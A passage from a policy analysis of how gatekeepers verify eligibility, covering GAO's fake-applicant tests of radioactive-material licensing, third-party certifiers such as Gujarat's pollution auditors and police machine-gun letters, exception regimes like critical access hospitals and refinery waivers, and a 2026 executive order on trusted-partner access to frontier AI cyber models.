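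The NRC suspended its licensing programme after GAO briefed it on June 1, 2007, and on June 12 it issued interim guidance on when an examiner must visit or meet a new applicant. An independent panel that the NRC set up that autumn went further and recommended that companies with significant quantities of radioactive material write detailed security plans, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008). In a report, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee urged the NRC to reconsider the "apparent good-faith presumption" in its licensing.

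By the next test, the NRC was directing its own examiners and the agreement states to visit every unknown applicant. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes three fictitious companies with vacant premises, which the investigators did not try to disguise as working businesses. In two cases, the officials who visited asked enough questions to stop the licence. In the third, the official accepted the company's assurances without examining key aspects of the business. GAO altered the resulting licence and got sellers to commit to supplying several category 3 quantities that together reached category 2.

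White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, pointed out in the agency's public reply that GAO had succeeded in only one of three attempts. That is better than in 2007, but an attacker needs only one licence, and three attempts are too few to estimate the true catch rate precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 9 to 99 per cent.

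The NRC wrote to the then 37 agreement states, trained officials to conduct visits and set up two working groups. In 2019 it clarified which applicants count as unknown, required in-person visits to all of them and added questions about security. GAO accepted that this met its recommendation on visits.

In its third test, GAO used forged licences instead of applying for real ones. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), its shell companies used them to buy a category 3 quantity from two vendors, then refused the shipments at the point of delivery. Better site visits could not have prevented this, because a buyer with a forged licence never meets the licensing authority. Only the vendor can catch the forgery, and only by asking the authority whether the licence is real.

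GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require vendors to verify category 3 licences. The NRC agreed with the requirement but planned no immediate action because it was already drafting a rule. Its staff had advised against such a requirement in 2017, but the commissioners had asked for a draft anyway. The draft, which reached them in December 2022, would have required vendors to confirm these licences through the NRC's verification system or with the authority that issued them.

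In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two, and NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024) announced that the agency was dropping the rule. Wright, in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, approved minor updates to the accepted methods but rejected the stricter checks on applicants and sellers. Part of the wider dispute is about which harms to count. GAO argues that a category 3 quantity in a dirty bomb could cause billions of dollars in socioeconomic costs, and its 2024 report *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* asked Congress to consider directing the NRC to include such costs in its decisions. If deaths and injuries are the main concern, category 3 looks much less urgent, and the cost to sellers matters more.

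For category 3, a seller in July 2026 could therefore still rely on a copy of a licence or on the buyer's written assurance. The text of that rule dates from 1973, and the NRC last amended it in 1978, when altering an official document convincingly took more skill than it does with today's software. The rule has drifted, in the sense used in the opening section. The NRC has also been developing security features for the licences, including QR codes. It deferred the work in favour of other upgrades, and as of March 2026 it expected to finish in early 2027.

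### The military surplus test

Since 1991 a Defense Department programme has passed surplus equipment to law enforcement agencies. The Defense Logistics Agency runs the programme and decides which agencies may take part. GAO invented a federal law enforcement agency and applied in its name. The fictitious agency obtained more than 100 controlled items worth an estimated $1.2 million, FEDweek reported. The items included night-vision goggles, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs, some of which could become lethal with parts that anyone can buy.

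GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) found weak controls for keeping ineligible applicants out of the programme. This failure is more surprising than the NRC's, because it is far easier to verify that a federal agency exists than to verify a private company's intentions. The government knows which agencies it has created, so confirming an application directly with the agency should settle the question. The Defense Logistics Agency began drawing up memorandums of understanding with the participating federal agencies, which gives it a contact at each one besides the person who filled in the form.

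### Does weak verification widen the criterion itself?

In all of these tests, gatekeepers failed to apply a criterion and allowed false admissions or purchases. There is also an argument that such failures eventually change the criterion itself. Ineligible applicants who get in would become precedents for later applicants and a constituency with an interest in keeping access open. The gatekeeper would stop applying a condition it cannot check, and someone would eventually rewrite the text to match what officials already do.

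The tests are strong evidence that ineligible applicants can get licences. They do not show how many have, because the investigators tested the controls and did not search the records for bogus licence holders.

There is much less evidence that those people become a constituency. The nearest examples involve people who met the wording of a rule. The SEC declined to raise its wealth thresholds partly because higher ones would exclude people who had already invested, and employers with exempt health plans defended the clause that exempted them. Someone who got in with a forged licence has good reason to keep quiet. A constituency is more likely to form where the gatekeeper is openly lenient and applicants have come to depend on it, as with the hypothetical pest controllers whose classroom days counted as practice. There is no real example of this in the radioactive-material and surplus tests.

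Officials sometimes give up requirements that they have failed to enforce. Companies that distribute consumer products containing a little radioactive material, such as smoke detectors, must send the NRC an annual report. In a proposed rule of May 2026, NRC (2026) says it has not received complete or timely information since 2013 and has seldom used what it received. It proposes to abolish the report and ask for records when it needs them. This resembles the predicted sequence, but the requirement concerns reporting and not eligibility, and abolishing a report that is seldom used may be sensible.

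A check that finds nothing is also easy to abandon. People with unescorted access to category 1 and 2 material must undergo a new background investigation every ten years. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) proposes to end this requirement because no reinvestigation since 2013 has led an employer to revoke someone's access. Perhaps nobody became untrustworthy, but the reinvestigations may also be poor at detecting people who did, or the prospect of one may deter people from misconduct. There has also been time for little more than one round of ten-year checks. The NRC points out that employers can withdraw access whenever they learn something new, but reinvestigations are one of the ways they learn it.

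Regulators can also loosen their reading of a rule years before they change its text. Two qualified people must be present when a company takes gamma-ray images at a temporary site, for example to inspect a weld. Until 2021 the NRC required both to watch the operation directly. It then decided that the second person could do other tasks nearby while staying aware of the work, and cancelled a planned amendment because the new reading had resolved the issue. The NRC now proposes to reword the regulation to match. It said that experience had shown the stricter reading to be unnecessary for safety, but did not say that the rule was hard to check. The rule also governs how licensed companies work, not who gets a licence.

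Another change in the same package affects eligibility much more directly. For some lower-risk uses, including portable gauges, a company could choose a "standard general license" instead of applying for an individual one. It would submit a registration, a fee and a "certification of understanding". If this route drops the visit to unknown applicants, it will remove the check that stopped two of the three fictitious companies in GAO's second test. The NRC argues that the individual licences for these uses are already almost identical and that applying for them is too burdensome for the risk involved. It would keep equivalent inspections and cap the quantities a company could hold. If the risk is as low as the NRC believes, this broadening could be justified.

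Both of the NRC's 2026 proposals respond to a May 2025 executive order that told it to revise its regulations wholesale. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists both as due to become final on March 31, 2027. The NRC has not argued that it wants the new route because it cannot check applicants. Political pressure to reduce burdens can both weaken checks and widen eligibility, in which case the weak checks did not cause the widening.

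Each part of the argument except the constituency therefore has some support, but the support comes from different rules and often for different reasons, and no case here shows the whole sequence from a false admission to a rewritten criterion. There is good evidence that weak verification causes false admissions, but little evidence that false admissions lead officials to change the rule. Even the category 3 gap does not quite show erosion through tolerated evasion. The NRC has known about this weakness since 2007 and has left it in place, but GAO's tests do not show that a group of real buyers has used it.

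### When exposure tightens the rules

In several of the same episodes, however, public exposure of weak verification led the gatekeeper to check more strictly, and the criterion did not widen. After two embarrassing tests, the NRC replaced optional visits with in-person visits for all unknown applicants. The Defense Logistics Agency started to formalise its dealings with federal agencies.

The exception is the seller's check on category 3 licences, which stayed the same even after three tests exposed its weakness. This may be because it was harder to change. The NRC could change its instructions to examiners through guidance, and in 2007 it did so within two weeks. Making sellers confirm licences required amending a regulation, which took years of drafting and then needed a majority of the commissioners. It would also have put the work on private companies, whereas site visits mostly took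 up the regulators' own time. With so few cases, this is only a plausible explanation, but it gives a gatekeeper a reason to decide in advance who may tighten a check after a failed test, and to let them do so without reopening the whole rule.

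## Choosing and paying outside certifiers

When a gatekeeper cannot check an applicant itself, it can accept the word of a certifier who knows things the gatekeeper could learn only at great expense or by intruding on people's privacy. A school cannot tell whether a vaccine would harm a particular child, so it accepts a doctor's statement. An environmental agency with thousands of factories to regulate accepts pollution readings from private auditors. Employers confirm what their employees' duties are, and police chiefs vouch for their departments' need for weapons.

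Applicants usually choose and pay their own certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Applicants will return to a certifier who approves them and avoid one who doesn't. Strict certifiers therefore lose business, and applicants who would fail elsewhere learn which certifiers are lenient. A certifier who has already decided to approve an applicant can also save the cost of an examination.

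Letting applicants choose their certifier also makes the most lenient certifier matter more than the average one. Suppose 95 of the 100 doctors in a city would refuse to sign a baseless exemption. A parent who can consult any of them only has to find one of the other five, and parents tell each other which doctors will sign.

Vehicle emissions tests show this pressure. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. Competition may not be the cause, since places with many stations may differ in other ways, but the loss of these customers is what we would expect if stations are under pressure to pass vehicles. Bennett and colleagues expect the problem to be worse where rules restrict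 competition on price, presumably because a station that cannot offer a cheaper test can still offer an easier one. However, in a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat tried changing these incentives in a randomised experiment. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm that the plant hires and pays. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

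The safeguards did little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the required measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They included all 473 plants, mostly textile factories, that were subject to this kind of audit in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

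The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again at the same places for a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but not when.
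- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, to find out how accurate ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 73 per cent of these plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

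Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Auditors still shaded some results, reporting 39 per cent of plants just under the limit for particles, while the colleges found only 14 per cent there.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the result. Vetting certifiers more carefully may not be enough to solve the problem, because these firms already had the regulator's approval and still changed their reports with the terms of the job.

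The new system also reduced average pollution at the plants by 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise of less than three percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limit.

Pollution could fall without a clear rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it threatened or ordered one of these penalties in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants polluting at over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave other plants, since accurate certification changes behaviour only as far as the gatekeeper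 acts on it.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because all the plants under the new system received the same package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately. They have weaker evidence on the bonus for accuracy, which began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution jumped at that point under the new system but not under the old one. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

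The parts also seem to depend on each other. If the plant still chooses its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. If the fee rises without back-checks, the auditor can keep the money and invent the readings, or pass some of it back to the plant. The emissions study also suggests that the parts depend on each other, since testers could compete on leniency if prices were fixed but customers still chose their tester.

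The researchers put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. Two years may also be too short to show how people would adapt. The colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors they checked. A second team could repeat the auditors' measurements within days, but many certificates of eligibility rest on a judgement or an intention, which is harder to recheck.

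### Medical exemptions from school vaccination

A medical exemption from vaccination depends on that kind of judgement. California requires children to have certain vaccinations before they start school. Until 2016, parents could opt out because of their personal beliefs. Senate Bill 277, passed in 2015, ended that option but kept medical exemptions, which required a licensed doctor's statement that a child's physical condition or medical circumstances ruled out a vaccine.

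Medical exemptions then rose, according to CSBA's *Immunization requirements for California students*, and the legislature responded in 2019 with Senate Bill 276. From 2020, the law required clinically trained state staff to review schools' immunisation reports each year and identify schools where fewer than 95 per cent of pupils were fully immunised, as well as doctors who had submitted five or more exemptions in a calendar year. Since 2021, doctors have had to issue new exemptions through a state database and follow criteria from national medical bodies. Schools can verify each exemption in the same database instead of relying on a paper document from the parent.

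The earlier rise does not prove that doctors were signing false certificates. Some parents of children with real medical conditions may have used the personal-belief exemption because it was easier, and first asked a doctor when the legislature ended it. But the legislature still let individual doctors decide who qualified for a medical exemption, so parents who wanted to refuse vaccines had a strong motive to look for a sympathetic doctor.

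After the database opened, permanent medical exemptions became rarer. They covered 0.3 per cent of kindergarteners in 2021–22, or 1,511 children, according to KidsData, which publishes the state's figures. The share fell to 0.2 per cent in 2022–23 and 0.1 per cent in 2023–24, according to California Department of Public Health reports. It was still 0.1 per cent in 2024–25, according to the department's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025*. In private schools it fell faster, from 0.8 per cent in 2022–23 to 0.2 per cent in 2024–25.

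Both the timing and the national trend are consistent with state review having had an effect. The share of US kindergarteners with any exemption rose from 2.5 per cent in 2019–20 to 3.6 per cent in 2024–25, mainly because of non-medical exemptions, according to KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline*. The share reached 4.2 per cent the following year, according to TurnTo23, a Californian television station. California's medical exemptions fell while demand for exemptions was apparently growing elsewhere.

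But California had no comparison group like Gujarat's. The database, the national criteria and the scrutiny of individual doctors came from the same legislation, so their effects are hard to separate. The pandemic also disrupted schooling and record-keeping in the same years.

Some families may also have switched to another exemption. The 2015 law lifted the vaccination requirement for home-based private schools and for public independent study without classroom teaching, and it let pupils with special-education plans keep receiving their services. The share of kindergarteners who were in these groups and lacked required vaccines rose from 0.5 per cent in 2016–17 to 3.1 per cent in 2024–25. Nearly three-quarters of them were in independent study. In El Dorado County, where 38 per cent of pupils attended virtual schools, 39.6 per cent of pupils in those schools had all their vaccines, compared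 with 95.6 per cent in classroom-based schools.

Lost medical exemptions can explain only a little of that recent growth. They fell by about a tenth of a percentage point between 2022–23 and 2024–25, while the other group grew by eight-tenths. Independent study programmes expanded during the pandemic, so more children were enrolling in them anyway. The wider use of this route is also not clearly erosion, because a child who learns at home is less likely to infect classmates. Still, one kind of exemption can become rarer without more children being vaccinated. The share of Californian kindergarteners with all their required vaccines fell from 94.1 to 93.7 per cent over those two years.

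The main objection to state review is that it may deny exemptions to children who really cannot have a vaccine. A doctor may know that a child reacted badly to an earlier dose, or has a rare condition that general criteria do not cover well. A specialist who treats many such children will reach the five-exemption threshold, while a careless doctor who signs four will not. The specialist may then turn away a deserving patient to avoid an investigation. The published exemption rate cannot show whether this happens, because it falls whether doctors refuse false claims or true ones. To find out, the state would have to examine a sample of refused requests as well as granted exemptions. The threshold is a defensible reason to open a file, but a much less defensible reason to presume that the doctor did something wrong.

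### Police letters for machine guns

American law generally bans the transfer or possession of machine guns made after May 1986, with an exception for government agencies. A police department that wants to buy one, or have a dealer demonstrate one, can send a "law letter" to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The police chief who signs a demonstration letter is the certifier, and if ATF accepts the letter, the dealer can acquire a gun that few people can lawfully obtain.

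Dorian LaCourse, the police chief of Addyston, Ohio, a village of about 1,000 people, signed letters falsely claiming that his department was interested in buying various machine guns. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Ohio Police Chief Sentenced*, two Indiana dealers used the letters to obtain guns, never demonstrated any to his department, and resold some for five or six times the purchase price. LaCourse also ordered German-made guns in the department's name with the dealers' money. The scheme brought in about 200 machine guns, and the dealers paid LaCourse more than $11,500.

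Brad Wendt, the police chief of Adair, Iowa, certified his own gun purchases. He owned two gun stores, and 17 days after taking office he wrote his first certification letter, to obtain a machine gun for one of them. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Adair Police Chief Sentenced to 60 Months in Federal Prison* reports nearly 40 letters for 90 guns over four years. He bought one model for $2,080 apiece and sold two of them for $25,000 each, according to the appeal judgment, *United States of America v. Brad Wendt* (FindLaw). A jury convicted him of conspiracy, false statements and illegal possession of a machine gun. In March 2026 an appeals court upheld the convictions over the letters and reversed the one for possession (Erickson, 2026).

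Prosecutors have made similar accusations elsewhere. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *North Carolina and North Dakota Police Chiefs and Federal Firearms Licensees Indicted* (2023) announced charges against the chiefs of Coats, North Carolina, and Ray, North Dakota. The indictment alleges that they signed letters without expecting any demonstration to take place. One participant, the firearms instructor Larry Vickers, pleaded guilty to joining the alleged conspiracy.

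Comparing the letters with the size of each department would have raised questions quickly. The figures for Coats and Ray come from court papers quoted in *United States of America v. Larry A. Vickers* (Williams, 2023).

| Department | Full-time officers | Letters | Guns | Guns per officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addyston, Ohio | 1 | Several | About 200 | About 200 |
| Adair, Iowa | 2 | Nearly 40 | 90 | 45 |
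| Ray, North Dakota (alleged) | 1 | 32 | 73 | 73 |
| Coats, North Carolina (alleged) | 7 | 53 | 92 | 13 |

These ratios would not have proved fraud, because a demonstration gun stays with the dealer and a department may want to see several models before it buys one. But a department with one officer is very unlikely to need demonstrations of 73 guns in five years. In Coats, the town supervisor had to approve any expense above $300, so a call to the town hall could have shown whether the department had any prospect of buying the guns its chief asked to see.

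Checking the need for each gun would have revealed more than checking size alone. Wendt wrote three letters in 18 months asking for a demonstration of the same model. He also requested a demonstration of another model that his department already had, and two days later wrote to buy three more. Under its rule, ATF asks for "specific information" about the government customers who would want a demonstration, so it had grounds to demand more than a signature. ATF also licenses gun dealers, so it could have noticed that Wendt was both the chief and the store owner.

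A size check works less well for large forces. Prosecutors say a former New Mexico sheriff, whom they did not charge, sent 127 letters for 598 guns (Maryland Matters, *Maryland’s U.S. attorney charges out-of-state police chiefs, firearms dealers*). His county includes the state's largest city, so the number of guns per officer would look much less unusual. Counting letters per signatory would still have flagged him for review.

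Unusual letters can have an innocent explanation, and a jury may reject a suspicion based on them. In Frederick County, Maryland, federal prosecutors charged a sheriff and a gun-shop owner over similar letters. A jury acquitted the owner on all counts after five hours of deliberation, and the prosecutors then dropped the case against the sheriff, News From The States reported. Anyone who finds unusual letters through the screening described here should therefore ask the department about them before drawing a conclusion about the chief.

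The Addyston and Adair guns were false admissions. They show how long a certifier can abuse a criterion when the gatekeeper judges each certificate separately and never looks at the signatory's record. They do not show erosion in the sense used here, because the prosecutions contain no evidence that ATF knew the letters were worthless and kept accepting them.

### Setting the certifier's terms

**Who assigns the certifier.** Where any competent certifier can do the job, the gatekeeper should assign one at random from an approved pool. This works for pollution readings, and it would work for outside inspections of security firms seeking access to an AI model. It works less well for children's medical exemptions, because a child's own doctor knows the child's history, or for police weapons purchases, because a department has only one chief. In those cases, the gatekeeper can let the usual person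 certify first and then choose a second certifier itself, such as another doctor for a doubtful exemption or the town council for a weapons purchase.

The applicant can still pay, as long as the money goes through a pool and the certifier receives the same fee whatever it finds. The fee has to cover the cost of an honest audit. If an audit costs 40,000 rupees and the regulator sets the fee at 24,000, certifiers will lose money unless they invent readings. Pooled fees don't prevent bribes, so certifiers' work also needs to be rechecked.

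A lenient certifier, much like an applicant who lies, weighs the gain from cheating against the risk of being caught, which depends on how often someone rechecks the work. If the gatekeeper rechecks one certificate in five, and a recheck always exposes a false one, the certifier must stand to lose at least five times what it would gain from issuing a false certificate. If the gatekeeper rechecks only one in fifty, the loss must be at least fifty times the gain.

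Random rechecks are especially effective against certifiers who sign often. If ATF had followed up one letter in twenty, it would have had an 87 per cent chance of examining at least one of 40 letters from the same chief. In Gujarat's second year, rechecks of a fifth of the readings determined an auditor's pay for every audit under the new system. Someone also has to watch the people who do the rechecks, or replace them from time to time, because certifiers will have a reason to befriend them.

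**Penalties for false certificates.** LaCourse received three years' probation, including six months of home detention, and an $11,800 fine, about what the dealers had paid him. A fine that only cancels the gain deters only someone who is certain to be caught, so most of the deterrent has to come from the conviction and the loss of the job. Wendt's five years in prison and $50,000 fine are a much stronger deterrent, but a court imposed them after four years of letters. A gatekeeper can act sooner by refusing further certificates from the signatory and re-examining the old ones.

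The wording of a certificate affects whether the certifier is ever punished for lying. Wendt wrote that his department was not acquiring the guns for resale, and the resales helped show that this was false. A vague expression of interest is much harder to disprove, so the gatekeeper should ask for facts that someone can later check, such as the date of a planned demonstration and the budget for a purchase.

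Certifiers who are penalised only for false approvals tend to refuse anyone who looks doubtful. Gujarat's bonus partly avoided this by rewarding accuracy. California reviews only the exemptions that doctors grant, so a doctor risks nothing with the state by wrongly refusing one. Where a gatekeeper can re-examine refusals, a certifier's record should include wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

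## Deciding borderline cases and exceptions

Some applicants will not fit a criterion, however carefully the gatekeeper drafts it and chooses its certifiers. Suppose the developer of the attack-code model requires a testing firm to have been in business for a year, and four experienced testers apply ten months after leaving a larger company together. The developer has to decide whether their work at the larger company counts toward the year. Now suppose a hospital under attack asks the developer to admit a firm whose accreditation lapsed last week. That firm clearly does not meet the criterion, but refusing it could leave the hospital without help.

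The four testers are a borderline case because it is unclear whether they meet the criterion. The hospital's firm clearly fails to meet it and so needs an exception. If a gatekeeper describes every exception as a generous reading of the rule, it will report no exceptions. Both kinds of decision require discretion, and a regime without it would refuse people its drafters would have wanted to admit. But officials with discretion hear far more from some people than from others.

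### Why discretion leans towards admission

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz, argues that the US Congress, which seemed to neglect its supervision of federal agencies, was supervising them by a method that took less effort than the one scholars had looked for. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's decisions for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they set up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and step in when someone does. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that nobody minds. When they rely on alarms, the complainants do most of the searching, and the legislators get credit for solving problems that their supporters care about.

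Alarms work only for errors that somebody notices, and wrong refusals are much easier to notice than false admissions. Applied to eligibility, McCubbins and Schwartz's argument implies that if superiors supervise a gatekeeper through complaints, nearly all the errors they hear about will be alleged wrong refusals. Officials will therefore have to justify refusing people but may never have to justify admitting everybody.

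This effect can be strong. Suppose that each refusal causes the official one unit of trouble, and that admitting someone causes 100 units if investigators later trace a crime by that person back to the decision. If this happens with one in twenty unqualified people admitted, the official minimises expected trouble by admitting anyone whose chance of being unqualified is below 20 per cent. If it happens with one in two, the cut-off drops to 2 per cent. The cut-off depends on how likely the official is to be blamed, so it can be far too lenient for a capability whose misuse is hard to trace.

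### When officials refuse too much

The same calculation predicts excessive caution where harm is easy to trace. Medicines are the standard example. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and the harm traced to its decision, but patients who die while a good drug awaits approval rarely know that it could have saved them. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half, though how much of the fall was due to the new rules is disputed. The pressure on the FDA changed when people waiting for drugs organised. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the agency expanded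 its accelerated routes.

Visas for foreign scientists followed a similar course after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2004 GAO, the congressional audit office, found that security checks on science students and scholars took 67 days on average. Universities and scientific societies protested, and a year later GAO put the average at about 15 days. These were delays, not refusals, and some of the checks had a sound purpose. But because the attackers had entered the United States on visas, consular officers had an obvious reason to refer doubtful cases for checking.

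So the tendency to use discretion to admit applicants holds only where the harm from a false admission is slow, spread thinly or hard to trace, and where refused applicants can make themselves heard. A recent disaster can reverse this tendency, at least until the people being kept out organise. In the next two cases, the harm from each admission fell on a very large number of people or on competitors who did not know about it.

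### Critical access hospitals

In 1997 Congress created the status of "critical access hospital" for small rural hospitals. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays these hospitals based on their actual costs, which usually pays more than the standard rates. The status is a financial benefit, not a dangerous capability, but it shows what can happen to an exception that never expires.

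The main criterion was distance. A hospital had to be more than 35 miles by road from the nearest other hospital, or more than 15 miles in mountainous areas or areas with only secondary roads. A state could waive this rule by declaring a hospital a "necessary provider", a term each state defined for itself. States had a very strong incentive to grant waivers, because a waiver kept a local hospital open while Medicare paid the bill.

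The number of critical access hospitals rose from a few dozen in 1999 to nearly 1,300 in early 2006. In late 2003 Congress voted to end the states' power to waive the distance rule, effective January 1, 2006. Several hundred more hospitals obtained the status before that date, and hospitals that had waivers when the power ended kept them permanently.

In 2013 the health department's inspector general reported, in *Most Critical Access Hospitals Would Not Meet the Location Requirements If Required to Re-enroll in Medicare*, that 849 of 1,329 hospitals (64 per cent) would have failed to meet those requirements. Medicare's administrators could not remove most of them, because the law permanently exempted necessary providers from the distance rule. The inspector general estimated that removing critical access status from hospitals within 15 miles of another hospital would have saved Medicare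 and its patients $449 million in 2011.

The exception had therefore become the ordinary way to qualify. This does not show that the hospitals were unnecessary, because distance is a crude measure of need, and a hospital 20 miles from the next may serve many old or poor people who cannot easily travel. The inspector general measured location, not each community's need. But nobody else was required to reassess need either, so a waiver that a state granted in 2000 because of local poverty would survive even if the area had since become rich. The original waivers may have been justified broadening, but keeping one without review after its reason has lapsed is erosion by drift, and nobody knows how often this has happened.

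The inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators seek the power to reassess these hospitals. The administrators agreed, but the exemption was still in place more than a decade later. The estimated saving was about $9 a year per Medicare enrollee, whereas the residents of a town would clearly notice losing their hospital.

### Small-refinery exemptions

American fuel law, by contrast, grants exemptions that last only a year. Refiners must blend biofuels such as ethanol into petrol and diesel, or buy credits from companies that have done so. Congress exempted small refineries, those that process no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, until 2011. After that, a small refinery could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to extend its exemption because of "disproportionate economic hardship". Congress did not define the phrase, but it told the EPA to consult the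 Department of Energy, which scores each refinery's circumstances.

By August 2019 the EPA had published these totals. A credit represents roughly a gallon of ethanol.

| Year of the duty | Petitions granted | Credits waived (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 190 |
| 2014 | 8 | 210 |
| 2015 | 7 | 290 |
| 2016 | 19 | 790 |
| 2017 | 35 | 1,820 |
| 2018 | 31 | 1,430 |

The EPA refused only one petition for 2016, one for 2017 and six for 2018. Most of the rise in exemptions followed the change of administration in January 2017, but there were also legal reasons for it. In late 2015, congressional appropriators had told the Department of Energy to recommend half an exemption for refineries that met only one part of its hardship test. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had been too strict in requiring a threat to a refinery's survival. Neither change explains why the EPA then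 gave full exemptions to refineries for which the Department of Energy had recommended half, so that part of the rise looks like stretching of the criteria.

Each exemption reduced demand for biofuel, so biofuel producers had a strong incentive to object. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected parties to raise objections, should have been well suited to this case. But the EPA treated the refineries' names and its individual decisions as confidential business information. The producers learned of some exemptions only from the press and refining companies' financial filings, and could not challenge them until then.

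Once they could sue, the dispute moved mainly to the courts. In January 2020 an appeals court struck down three exemptions, partly because the refineries had let earlier ones lapse and so had nothing to "extend". The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling in June 2021, by six votes to three. It did not review another ground for the ruling, that the hardship must come from the biofuel duty itself.

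Under President Biden, the EPA built on that ground by arguing that all refiners pay about the same for credits and recover the cost in their fuel prices, so the duty could not cause any of them disproportionate hardship. In April and June 2022 it refused 105 petitions, including 31 that it had previously granted for 2018. It did not make those 31 refineries hand over the missing credits, so the reversal cost them little. Two appeals courts then found the blanket reasoning unlawful, one in 2023 and the other in 2024.

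In August 2025, under the second Trump administration, the EPA decided 175 petitions for the years 2016 to 2024. It granted 63 full exemptions and 77 half exemptions, refused 28 petitions and found 7 ineligible, so four-fifths of the petitions received at least half an exemption. The EPA now generally followed the Department of Energy's scores, including when the Department recommended half an exemption. It decided another batch of petitions in November.

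Between 2013 and 2025, the EPA used the same three words to justify a moderate policy, a generous one, a total refusal and a generous one again. The pressure to grant exemptions was real but not decisive, since the EPA under Biden resisted it completely. The outcome depended mostly on who ran the agency and what the courts would accept. A vague standard for exceptions allows policy to swing sharply in both directions, so a refiner planning an investment cannot rely on either leniency or strictness.

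### Trusted partners under Executive Order 14409

Fuel companies at least knew the wording of the criteria they had to meet. Since June 2026, the US government has been helping to choose who gets early access to the most capable AI models, but it has not published any conditions applicants must meet.

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. It told officials to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

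The order gives a purpose for this early access, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it sets no eligibility criterion. The closest provision is a separate instruction to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a hospital that was refused access could not rely on it in court.

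The order also created a clearinghouse where government and industry pool their findings about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. At the time, officials had not named the agency that would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

**Is participation voluntary?** The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing of AI models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took both offline. On June 26 the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the administration (O'Brien, 2026,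 *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI described this more mildly, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" in a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Telling officials who the customers are is different from asking permission to serve them, but the difference shrinks if the company waits to hear whether anyone objects.

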